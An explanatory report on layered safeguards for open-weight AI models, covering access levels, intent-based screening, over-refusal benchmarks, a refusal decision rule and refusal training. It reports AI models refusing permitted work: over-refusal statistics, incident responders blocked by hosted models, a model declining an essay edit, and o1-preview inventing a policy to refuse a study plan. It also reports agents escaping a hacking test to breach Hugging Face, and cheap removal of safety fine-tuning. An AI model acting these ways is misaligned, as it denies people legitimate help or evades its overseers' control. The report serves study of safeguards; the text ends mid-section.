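# Layered safeguards against misuse of open-weight AI models

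## What changes when a model's weights are released

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Developers who publish such models try to limit misuse with several safeguards at once. They can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to decline harmful requests, and screen requests and replies on the servers where they run it. Every download includes the protections trained into the parameters, called in-weights safeguards, but not the filters and monitors on the servers, called serving-layer safeguards. Most of the difficulties specific to open-weight models come from this difference.

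### Weights, tokens and hosting

A model's weights, also called parameters, are numbers that determine how much importance it gives each part of its input and store what it has learned (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in October 2026, has about 3 trillion weights.

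To answer a question, a program splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and uses the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. No step requires the developer, so someone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model offline.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it on additional data after its initial training. Developers use it to teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can use it for other purposes. It costs far less than the original training. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, an explainer from the time of GPT-4, cites a study that reversed the safety fine-tuning of several of Meta's Llama models for under $200.

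Most people use hosted models, which a company runs and customers reach through an app or through an application programming interface (API) that lets their own software send requests. Users run self-hosted models on computers they own or rent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code are all free of restrictions. The levels in between include chat apps, APIs, APIs that also allow fine-tuning, and downloadable weights.

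"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", which normally implies that the training data and code are available too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The distinction matters little for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model. Licence terms also add little protection. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes that their licence expressly prohibited.

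There are still good reasons to release weights. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, adapt the model to a task, and rely on a version that no provider can change or withdraw. Some safety research also requires access to the weights. Developers have commercial motives too. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, because it had run short of computing capacity. Krywko (2026) pointed out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights would let other companies host the model on their own machines.

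### Why nobody can recall a release

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that had more than 3 million downloads a month when the paper was written. If that model had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone switch to it.

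Sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can take a file down. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual misuse, though motivated people can still find copies that others have stored or posted elsewhere. The developer also can no longer check who uses the model, monitor what they do with it for patterns of abuse, or close their accounts.

The developer of an open-weight model has to get the safeguards built into the weights right by the time of publication, against attack methods that may not exist yet. With a hosted model, the developer can instead launch with a mediocre filter and improve it every week as failures come to light.

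### What counts as misuse

Misuse here means using a model intentionally to cause harm, as distinct from a model malfunctioning in honest hands. A few domains take up most of the attention:

- cyberattacks, meaning attempts to break into computer systems in order to steal, disrupt or destroy;
- chemical and biological weapons, which policy documents often group with radiological and nuclear ones under the abbreviation CBRN;
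- fraud and other crime that relies on generated content, including scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent;
- manipulation, meaning efforts to change what people believe or do without their full awareness.

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, uses "extreme" only for CBRN threats and cyberattacks, where a single success could do very great damage.

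The evidence is uneven across these domains. Harm from generated content is well documented, although Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common it is. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* showed in October 2026 that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Concern about biological weapons rests more on precaution. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help.

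### Two meanings of "tiered"

Discussions of safeguards use "tiered" in two senses. One is defence in depth, which means using independent layers of protection so that if one fails, the others still work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its members combine measures that limit a model's knowledge, shape its responses, detect misuse and control access, because they do not trust any one of these alone.

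Safeguards can also get stricter as the danger rises. "Graduated" is the clearer word for this, and "layered" for stacked defences. Strictness can vary by request, so that a question about laboratory safety gets a full answer while a question about making a pathogen spread more easily gets close scrutiny. It can also vary by model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts models into a green zone (publish the weights), a yellow zone (restrict or stage the release) and a red zone (suspend the release). The framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and from Z.AI, which develops the GLM models and therefore has a stake in where the boundaries are set.

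A developer that hosts a moderately dangerous model can manage the risk with customer checks, filters and oversight of its use. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that releasing the weights removes all of these safeguards, and they conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one.

### Four kinds of user

How many layers stand between a person and a harmful answer depends on where the model runs and who controls it.

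Someone who uses a model through the developer's own service faces every layer of safeguards the developer has built. Someone who uses it through another company's service gets the same weights with whatever screening that company has added, which may be thorough or nonexistent. Someone who runs the unmodified weights themselves faces only the safeguards built into the weights, plus any filter they install. If they modify the weights, they can also try to remove those built-in safeguards. Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activity in a way that can remove safeguards, and a safeguard's tamper resistance is how much tampering it can withstand.

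| Layer | Customer of the developer's service | Customer of another host | Person running unmodified weights | Person modifying the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering (dangerous material left out of training) | Acts | Acts | Acts | Acts until someone trains the material back in |
| Refusal training (the model learns to decline or limit help) | Acts | Acts, unless the host serves an altered copy | Acts | Often easy to remove |
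| Input classifier (screens requests) | Acts if the developer runs one | Acts only if the host runs one | Acts only if the user installs one | None, unless the user wants one |
| Reasoning monitor (checks the model's reasoning or partial output as it appears) | Acts if the developer runs one | Acts only if the host runs one | Acts only if the user installs one | None, unless the user wants one |
| Output classifier (screens replies) | Acts if the developer runs one | Acts only if the host runs one | Acts only if the user installs one | None, unless the user wants one |
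| Account review (warnings, limits and bans) | Acts if the developer runs it | Acts only if the host runs it | None | None |

"Acts" in this table means that the layer is present, not that it works. AISI reported that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the refusals did not last. Data filtering has a better record. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which it was ten times more effective against harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training. However, all four kinds of user can get around it, because a model that never learned a dangerous fact can still use that fact if someone supplies it in the request or through a search tool.

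Some developers publish a classifier alongside the weights, but anyone who has the weights can switch it off. It is still worth publishing because honest companies that build on the model get a ready-made filter, and unsophisticated abusers may not bother to remove it.

The last two columns are less distinct than they appear. Tse and colleagues rank potential abusers by skill and resources, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, through skilled developers and professional teams, to groups with resources comparable to a model developer's. Only one of them has to remove a model's safeguards, because once a capable team has done so and posted the result, an ordinary user can download and run it. This already happens on a large scale. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

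Size offers some protection against misuse of the largest models. At one byte per parameter, the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill about three terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary personal computer has. Tse and colleagues infer that the largest models are mainly at risk of misuse by well-resourced groups. The protection is temporary, since Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best AI performance within a year or less. Size also doesn't prevent misuse through a careless host that rents the large model out to anyone.

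### How evaluators measure safeguards

The harmful compliance rate, one of four measures that recur in the research, is the share of harmful test requests that a model goes along with. In August 2026 the nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, a series of offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks (those whose answers serve both legitimate and harmful ends). The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Some evaluators count every reply that is not a refusal as compliance, while others count only replies that would help an attacker, so the same model can score very differently.

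Over-refusal is the opposite error, in which the model refuses a request it should have answered. Its rate is the share of legitimate requests that the model refuses.

A classifier's false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags as harmful, and its miss rate is the share of harmful items it lets through. Both figures are necessary to judge how it will perform. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier has a false positive rate of 1% and a miss rate of 5%. It will block 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocks will be harmless. Making the classifier more lenient would block fewer harmless requests but let more harmful ones through.

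### How close open models are to closed ones

Safeguards on open-weight models matter more because the leading ones are now a few months behind the best closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each leading open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score overall, at 368.

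The lag grows by a day every day until the next strong open release. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. The method also understates the closed laboratories' lead, since they may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI put the average gap at four months for the first part of 2026, and Mozilla estimated about 4.4 months based on the length of tasks models can complete.

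The gap is somewhat wider in cybersecurity, where the danger is more direct. AISI found in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models trailed closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On short, specific tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI measured a gap of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. All these cyber results predate the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

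AISI treats the interval as preparation time. On these figures, defenders with access to the best closed models have about half a year to find and fix weaknesses before comparable abilities become available to people whom no provider can monitor or cut off.

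## Why requests are judged by intent rather than keywords

The simplest way to screen requests is a keyword rule, which blocks any text that contains a word from a list. The alternative, intent-based review, is to judge a request by its likely purpose, inferred from context. Developers can train the model itself to do this, using methods such as deliberative alignment, or use a separate classifier such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies a written policy.

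### How keyword rules fail

Keyword rules block harmless requests that contain an alarming word. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is a question about stopping a computer program. The same rules let through harmful requests in ordinary language. A request for help persuading an elderly stranger to move their savings to a new account need not contain any word that would belong on a list of dangerous terms. Adding words to the list catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

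Models can also learn to refuse based on keywords without being given a list. Developers often train them on large sets of risky questions paired with refusals, and *Oyster-I* (2025), a paper from Alibaba, argues that this teaches them to associate words such as "hack" and "drug" with refusing. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) measured the effect of single words on eight open-weight models by adding one unrelated, alarming word to the end of each of 130 requests that all eight had answered. Refusal rates rose in every model, by 10 to 49 percentage points. The requests came from a harmful set, so many of the extra refusals were arguably correct, but the added word was not a good reason to refuse.

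In computer security, attackers and defenders use the same vocabulary. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 legitimate requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests. They refused 30.5% of those containing terms such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest. Refusal rates were highest for system hardening (making a system harder to attack), at 43.8%, and malware analysis, at 34.3%. These figures are somewhat high because the study counted vague, generic replies as refusals.

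However, the models did more than match words. They apparently refused requests whose meaning was close to that of harmful ones. Campbell and colleagues tried to predict the refusals in several ways, scoring each on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based only on whether a request contained attack terms or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572. Predictions based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a whole text, scored 0.827. Judging requests by meaning is more sophisticated than using a word list, but it has the same weakness, because a person studying an attack to stop it will always sound somewhat like an attacker.

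### Measuring over-refusal

XSTest, an early test of over-refusal from 2023, pairs safe prompts that look unsafe with similar prompts that are unsafe, so a model can't do well by answering everything or refusing everything. OR-Bench expanded the idea to 80,000 prompts, with a harder subset and a set of toxic prompts for comparison. PHTest uses automatically generated prompts, and FalseReject provides data for training models not to over-refuse.

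Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, ran 21 open-weight models on XSTest, OR-Bench and two collections of prompts about demographic groups. They gathered more than 7 million replies and had two language models, both also among the 21, sort each one into refusal, safe answer or unsafe answer. These are some of their results on OR-Bench:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
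|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |

Across all 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless requests was almost uncorrelated with the rate of answering harmful ones (−0.03). Airavata refused more harmless requests than any other model and still answered more than a tenth of the harmful ones, while Qwen2.5 did well on both measures. So a high refusal rate is not evidence of safety, and a developer does not have to accept many wrong refusals to prevent harmful answers. The harmful-answer rates in the right-hand column are less certain than the over-refusal rates in the left, because the two judging models' verdicts matched closely on over-refusal but much less on which answers were harmful. All of the models tested are well behind the current leaders.

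Refusal rates from different tests are not comparable. Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless requests on OR-Bench but only 4.22% on XSTest. Newer kinds of model can refuse far more on tests designed for them. *AOR-Bench* (2026), which covers models that take spoken input, found that Qwen3-Omni refused 48.80% of harmless queries that sounded harmful and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.40%.

### Inferring a purpose nobody can observe

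A safeguard can only infer intent from the request and its context. *Oyster-I* models a conversation mathematically, with each user classed as benign, sensitive (asking about a delicate subject) or malicious. The user's type is hidden from the AI model, so it estimates the probability of each type and chooses its reply accordingly.

The paper also separates three properties of a request that a safe-or-unsafe label merges:

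- risk level, which is either none, a legal or ethical sensitivity, or a deliberate attack on the safeguards;
- risk category, meaning the subject, such as crime or geopolitics;
- risk intent, which distinguishes an inquiry from a harmful opinion and from a malicious instruction.

Judging requests by intent allows a model to treat a question about the chemical effects of cyanide differently from a demand for bomb-making instructions, even though both concern dangerous substances. Alibaba trained a model, Oyster-I, to reason about the user's purpose, then the type of risk, then the applicable guideline, before replying. On the Oyster-I paper's own test of safe and constructive answers, the model scored 0.56, against 0.61 for GPT-5.

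The three properties are less independent than the paper claims. Its highest risk level is defined by hostile behaviour, so the risk level partly measures intent again. None of the scales measures how much damage an answer could do, which is also needed to decide whether to answer.

Evidence about intent is useful only if it is more common among malicious users than honest ones, or the reverse. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people who ask a certain question are malicious. If honest and malicious users are equally likely to say "I'm a security researcher", the probability that a user who says it is malicious stays at 1 in 1,000. If honest users are 20 times as likely as malicious users to hold a certain verified credential, a user who holds it has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being malicious.

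A stated purpose is weak evidence of intent, because anyone can type one. It may even count against the user. The models that Campbell and colleagues tested refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, such as being on the defending team, and 11.6% of those that did not. A follow-up on the same tasks indicated that the statement itself was partly responsible. The models have probably learned to distrust such claims because people often use them to try to trick models. That suspicion is reasonable, but it meant that honest defenders did worse when they explained themselves.

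A request's specificity is better evidence of intent than its keywords. A question about how a type of software flaw works could come from almost anyone, while a request for an attack on one named company's server suggests a plan. It also matters how directly the user could act on the answer, since finished attack code leaves far less work to do than an explanation. Both properties also affect how much harm the answer could do, whatever the user's purpose.

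Earlier messages in a conversation can reveal a purpose that the latest one leaves out, or show that a series of innocuous questions adds up to a harmful project. Account history can reveal the same things over weeks. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes summarising individual interactions and then analysing the summaries for signs of misuse that appear only in aggregate, such as automated influence campaigns. The company can respond by adding instructions that steer the model's reply, warning the user or, in severe cases, closing the account.

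The last source of evidence is the setting. An operator, meaning a company that builds a product on a model, usually gives the model standing instructions called a system prompt, which might state that the users are hospital pharmacists or schoolchildren. Models do not use this information consistently. *AOR-Bench* compared a system prompt that asked for scrutiny with one that asked for helpfulness. Some models refused more when asked for scrutiny, while others barely changed or refused less in some categories.

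Much of the evidence about a user's intent disappears when someone downloads a model, because there is no account to review and the person running the model writes the system prompt. A self-hosted model can still consider the request and the earlier conversation, but a malicious user controls all of that text.

### One question in four contexts

Suppose someone asks for help confirming that a published flaw in a widely used web server can be exploited. Defenders do this to decide which repairs are urgent, and attackers do it before breaking in.

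If an anonymous user of a general chat app asks about a software flaw, with no earlier messages, they are most likely an administrator or a student, though they could be an attacker. A sensible reply explains the flaw, lists the affected versions and describes how to install the fix, but does not include working attack code.

An engineer might ask the same question in a coding tool while working on their own company's product. The open files show that they have the source code and a test copy of the server. This is better evidence than a job title, but it isn't conclusive, because an attacker can also set up a copy of freely available software. In this case, the model can reasonably help write a test that succeeds against the old version and fails against the repaired one. This request falls in a grey area on Anthropic's service. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, all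 customers can use the company's generally available models to find and patch flaws in their own code, but the company's classifiers may interrupt exploit validation.

A third person works on a company's in-house red team, which attacks the company's own systems with permission. The provider has checked the company's identity and security programme, and the company has confirmed that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Under these conditions, it is legitimate to supply a working exploit.

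In the fourth case, the user said earlier in the conversation that they planned to extort money from a hospital. The service should refuse, even if the user has passed every identity check. Anthropic prohibits requests with stated malicious intent at every level of access.

### When to refuse

A short calculation shows how sure a safeguard needs to be. Let p be the probability that the user is malicious, B the benefit of an answer to a benign user, and H the harm if a malicious user gets it. B and H must be in the same units. Answering has an expected value of

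(1 − p) × B − p × H

and refusing has a value of zero. Refusing is better when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × B, which rearranges to

p > B / (B + H).

If the harm equals the benefit, the threshold is 50%, and the service should answer unless the user is more likely than not to be malicious. If the harm is 100 times the benefit, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. If it is 10,000 times the benefit, the threshold is about 0.01%.

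Suppose again that 1 in 1,000 people asking are malicious. The service should answer when H is 100 and refuse when H is 10,000. To reverse that refusal, it would need evidence at least ten times as common among honest users as among malicious ones, and a plausible story doesn't qualify. No one can estimate the share of malicious users accurately enough to distinguish 1 in 5,000 from 1 in 20,000. For catastrophic subjects, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, the service should therefore decide by subject and give little weight to inferred intent. This differs from a keyword rule because the decision depends on what the answer would enable, and a question about a pathogen's history can contain all the same words but carry almost no risk.

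The calculation so far allows only a full answer or a refusal, but a partial answer is often better than either. Suppose that working attack code has B = 1 and H = 100, while an explanation of the flaw and its repair has B = 0.6 and H = 5. If 2% of the people asking are malicious, the code has an expected value of about −1.0 and the explanation about +0.5. The explanation is the best choice here and for any p between about 0.4% and 11%. Safe-completion training aims to produce such partial answers.

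H is only the additional harm that the answer causes, so it is smaller if the attacker could easily get the same help elsewhere. In an emergency, a wrong refusal can do serious harm, so B might be 50 instead of 1. With H = 100, that raises the threshold from 1% to 33%.

### Faked intent and verified access

Intent-based review is vulnerable to malicious people who lie, but keyword rules are no better protected, since anyone can choose different words. It is therefore sensible to weigh each piece of evidence by how hard it is to fake. Identity checks are much harder to fake than a sentence in a prompt, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) lists user verification and tiered access among the common safeguards of the Forum's members.

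Anthropic's programme for security professionals has had three tiers since October 2026. Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis, and is open to individuals and organisations. Red Team Access covers authorised attacks and exploit development, and is open only to organisations, with up to 75 users each. Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids, and allows up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each application for this tier with the US government.

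Anthropic asks individual applicants for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations must give their registration details and attest to security controls, and red teams also need professional credentials or evidence of past work. Without these controls, an intruder who stole an account would have the same access as the professional who owns it. Some activities are prohibited in every tier, including denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage. This fits the decision rule, since even a low probability of misuse outweighs the benefit of allowing them.

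Verification works only for hosted models, since a downloaded file runs equally well for anyone who receives a copy.

### Defenders who were refused

In July 2026, intruders broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), few if any earlier cyberattacks were known to have been driven by an AI agent. Rob T. Lee recounted for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, that the agents turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped from a test of their hacking ability.

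The responders wanted AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct what had happened. This meant submitting real attack commands to commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) identified Claude Opus and Fable as the models that largely refused. The responders switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what they said would usually take days. Hugging Face wrote that the safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker, but that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

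When staff at the security company ExtraHop asked AI agents to investigate a known Windows flaw by name, many models refused, according to TechTarget. Most completed the same investigation when the staff described it as unusual network behaviour, so the name seems to have mattered more than the task. *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier on Security, 2026) mentions that Claude Fable 5 declined to edit the essay because of its topic and passed the job to a less capable model.

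An engineer's blog post, techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), describes asking Claude Code to look for security weaknesses in a product the engineer was developing. Claude Code found one with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. Anthropic says patching known flaws is open to every customer, so this looks like an ordinary false positive. The engineer also objected to the proposed remedy, which was to apply for verification, hand over an identity document, accept data retention and wait for a decision that might be a refusal.

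Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. These waits are too long for someone under attack. Lee wrote for the SANS Institute that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is". According to the security company Vectra AI, Hugging Face later joined OpenAI's trusted-access programme, which relaxes safety filters for legitimate security work.

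Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* (2026) argues more broadly that defenders lose time to refusals while attackers choose models that don't refuse. In terms of the decision rule, a wrong refusal does more harm during an attack, and a refusal prevents less harm when attackers can get comparable help from an open-weight model. The second point applies only to abilities that open-weight models already have. When only the best closed models have an ability, refusing still denies attackers help with it for several months.

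These reports show that the problem is real but not how common it is. Several come from companies that sell security products, and none gives a refusal rate for current models. The competition data gives rates, but for models that are now two years old. Cisco Talos advises security teams to start by measuring how often their own tools refuse. It also suggests automatically sending refused requests to a model the team controls, which is often an open-weight one.

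### Bias and privacy

Inferences about intent can also be unfair. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latino people. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to a message expressing pride in being Jewish. Other groups got too little protection. Airavata gave unsafe answers to 8.99% of hostile prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group in the study.

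Errors like these resemble those of a keyword rule, because the mention of a group triggers the refusal. Better attention to purpose should reduce them, and developers can check whether it does by measuring error rates separately for each group. Verified access raises a different fairness problem. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the applicant to share its access. Both concerns are reasonable, but they mean an honest defender can be turned down because of where they work.

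Privacy is the hardest objection to answer, because better evidence about intent generally requires more information about the user. Anthropic groups conversations into broad topics to study how people use its models, which reveals little about any one person, but its account-level summaries are meant to identify accounts that cause concern. The verification programme requires data retention so that the company can monitor for misuse, although organisations already exempt for its most powerful models can stay exempt.

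The decision rule suggests that a provider can limit the intrusion by collecting histories and checking identities mainly for subjects of intermediate risk, such as exploit development. When an answer could do little harm, the service can answer without knowing anything about the user, and when the harm would be catastrophic, it should refuse almost everyone, so the information is of little use in either case.

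People who run a model themselves avoid this intrusion. Hugging Face said a second benefit of using GLM-5.2 was that no attacker data or stolen credentials left its systems.

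## Training the model to refuse

A model trained only to predict text will answer most harmful requests, and refusal training aims to change that. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested two early open-weight models on 330 harmful instructions, with GPT-4 judging the replies. Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions before safety training and 0% after it. For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 2.1%. The study also found that these reductions depended largely on the first few words of each reply.

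Developers usually train the model first on example refusals and then on preferences between replies. Since late 2024, some have also trained models to reason over a written policy before answering.

### Example refusals and preference training

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects harmful requests and pairs each one with a suitable refusal. For every token of the refusal, the training program checks what probability the model gave it and adjusts the weights to raise that probability. The number it tries to reduce, called the loss, is

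−[log p(first token) + log p(second token, given the first) + …]

A token the model gave a 1% probability adds 4.6 to the loss, while one it gave 90% adds only 0.1. Training therefore concentrates on tokens the model gave a low probability.

Examples show the model good replies, while preference training also shows it bad ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The program then adjusts the main model so that its replies score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, give its loss for one safe and one unsafe reply to the same request:

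−log σ(β × [log(p(safe) / p_ref(safe)) − log(p(unsafe) / p_ref(unsafe))])

Here p is the probability under the model in training, and p_ref is the probability under a frozen copy from before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss discourages the model from drifting away from the copy. At the start the two models are identical, so the square bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the safe reply and cuts that of the unsafe reply to a tenth of what it was, the loss falls to 0.55 when β is 0.1.

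Kumar and colleagues applied DPO to three open-weight models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, starting from versions without working safety training. On three sets of harmful requests, the average rate of harmful replies fell from about 85% to 23.5%. The test requests were deliberately unlike the training data. For instance, malware and cyberattacks made up 2.1% of the training prompts and 11.8% of the test prompts.

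Poor labels can also undermine preference training. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a popular public dataset, the preferred reply is the safer of two, but Kumar and colleagues found that 82.2% of the preferred replies were still unsafe. In another dataset, HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected replies were safe, because the people comparing replies often rejected one for being less helpful. A developer who used these labels without checking them would often reward harmful answers or penalise safe ones.

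### Reasoning over a written policy

With examples and preferences, a model has to infer the rules from many individual cases. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a way to teach it the rules directly. OpenAI used the method on its o-series, closed models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It has four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
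2. Give the model a request together with the relevant part of the safety policy, and have it reason about the policy and then answer. A reward model that can read the policy scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
3. Delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the requests, the reasoning and the answers. The model can no longer look the policy up, so it has to learn what the policy contains.
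4. Use reinforcement learning. The model writes new replies, the reward model scores them against the policy, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Nobody has to write the replies by hand. Earlier methods also used written rules. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, a model judges replies against a list of principles. But those methods used the rules only to label training data, so the model was not trained on the text of the rules.

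In its system card for o1, OpenAI (2024) compared that model with GPT-4o, an older model that answers without a chain of thought:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to difficult harmful requests | 71.3% | 92% |
| Safe replies in toxic conversations from real users | 94.5% | 98% |
| Harmless XSTest requests answered | 92.4% | 94% |
| Safe replies to requests combining text and images | 99% | 96% |
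| Harmless requests combining text and images answered | 48% | 96% |

o1 was safer than GPT-4o on difficult text requests without refusing more harmless ones. On requests with images, it was far more willing to answer harmless ones but slightly less safe. However, o1 differs from GPT-4o in much more than its safety training, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain came from deliberative alignment. OpenAI also tested o1 against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into answering, and reported large improvements. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *On Deliberative Alignment* that people had designed those jailbreaks for models that do not reason about a policy, and that they would develop new ones.

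Reasoning also makes new mistakes possible. OpenAI used a monitoring model to check about 100,000 replies that o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, gave to synthetic prompts. In 0.09% of the replies, o1-preview had apparently invented a policy and then withheld information because of it. In one case, a user asked for a study plan to support an application to a Chinese university. The model reasoned in its chain of thought that writing an admissions essay would be a form of cheating, and it refused.

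Other researchers have tried the method on open-weight models. The experiments in *STAIR* (early 2025) began with five open reasoning models, most of which failed to resist even simple harmful queries. The paper shows that the ability to reason does not make a model safe unless the model has also learned what to reason about.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used seven reasoning models to teach six non-reasoning models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. A larger or safer teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. The 14-billion-parameter student also lost 48% to 57% of its general ability when it learned from the reasoning of a weak teacher with 1.5 billion parameters.

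The students also behaved inconsistently. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight replies to each harmful request and found many cases in which a student that had failed on a single try gave a safe reply more than half the time. The unsafe replies resembled the original model's output, which suggests that the students kept some of its behaviour after learning the new reasoning. Choosing the reply least like the original model's output cut successful attacks by an average of 28% to 35%, depending on the benchmark, but it also lowered scores by 7.6% on a mathematics test and 11.4% on a general knowledge test. Whoever runs the model has to make this selection, so downloading the model doesn't provide the protection by itself.

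### Grading the answer instead of the request

Deliberative alignment, as OpenAI first used it, still had the model choose between answering and refusing. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) showed how badly this can work for dual-use requests. They asked OpenAI's o3 for the same technical details about igniting a fireworks material in two wordings. The model answered the neutral wording in full and flatly refused the more suspicious one. Since the information was the same, at least one of these responses was wrong.

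OpenAI's alternative, safe-completion training, grades the harm in the model's answer. The company rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour so that the main test is whether a reply would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model can answer a question about how car thieves operate with a broad overview of well-known methods, but not with working instructions. Intent still matters if a user states a plan to hurt someone, in which case the model should refuse even information it would normally give.

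The fine-tuning stage follows deliberative alignment, but the examples now contain three kinds of reply:

- a direct answer, when the request is harmless;
- a safe completion, which gives general guidance without operational detail;
- a refusal with a short reason and constructive alternatives, when even a partial answer would be unsafe.

The larger change is in reinforcement learning. One reward model scores the reply's safety, s, and another scores its helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

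r = h × s

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a useful alternative or a clear explanation of a refusal. Some invented scores for replies to a dual-use request show the effect:

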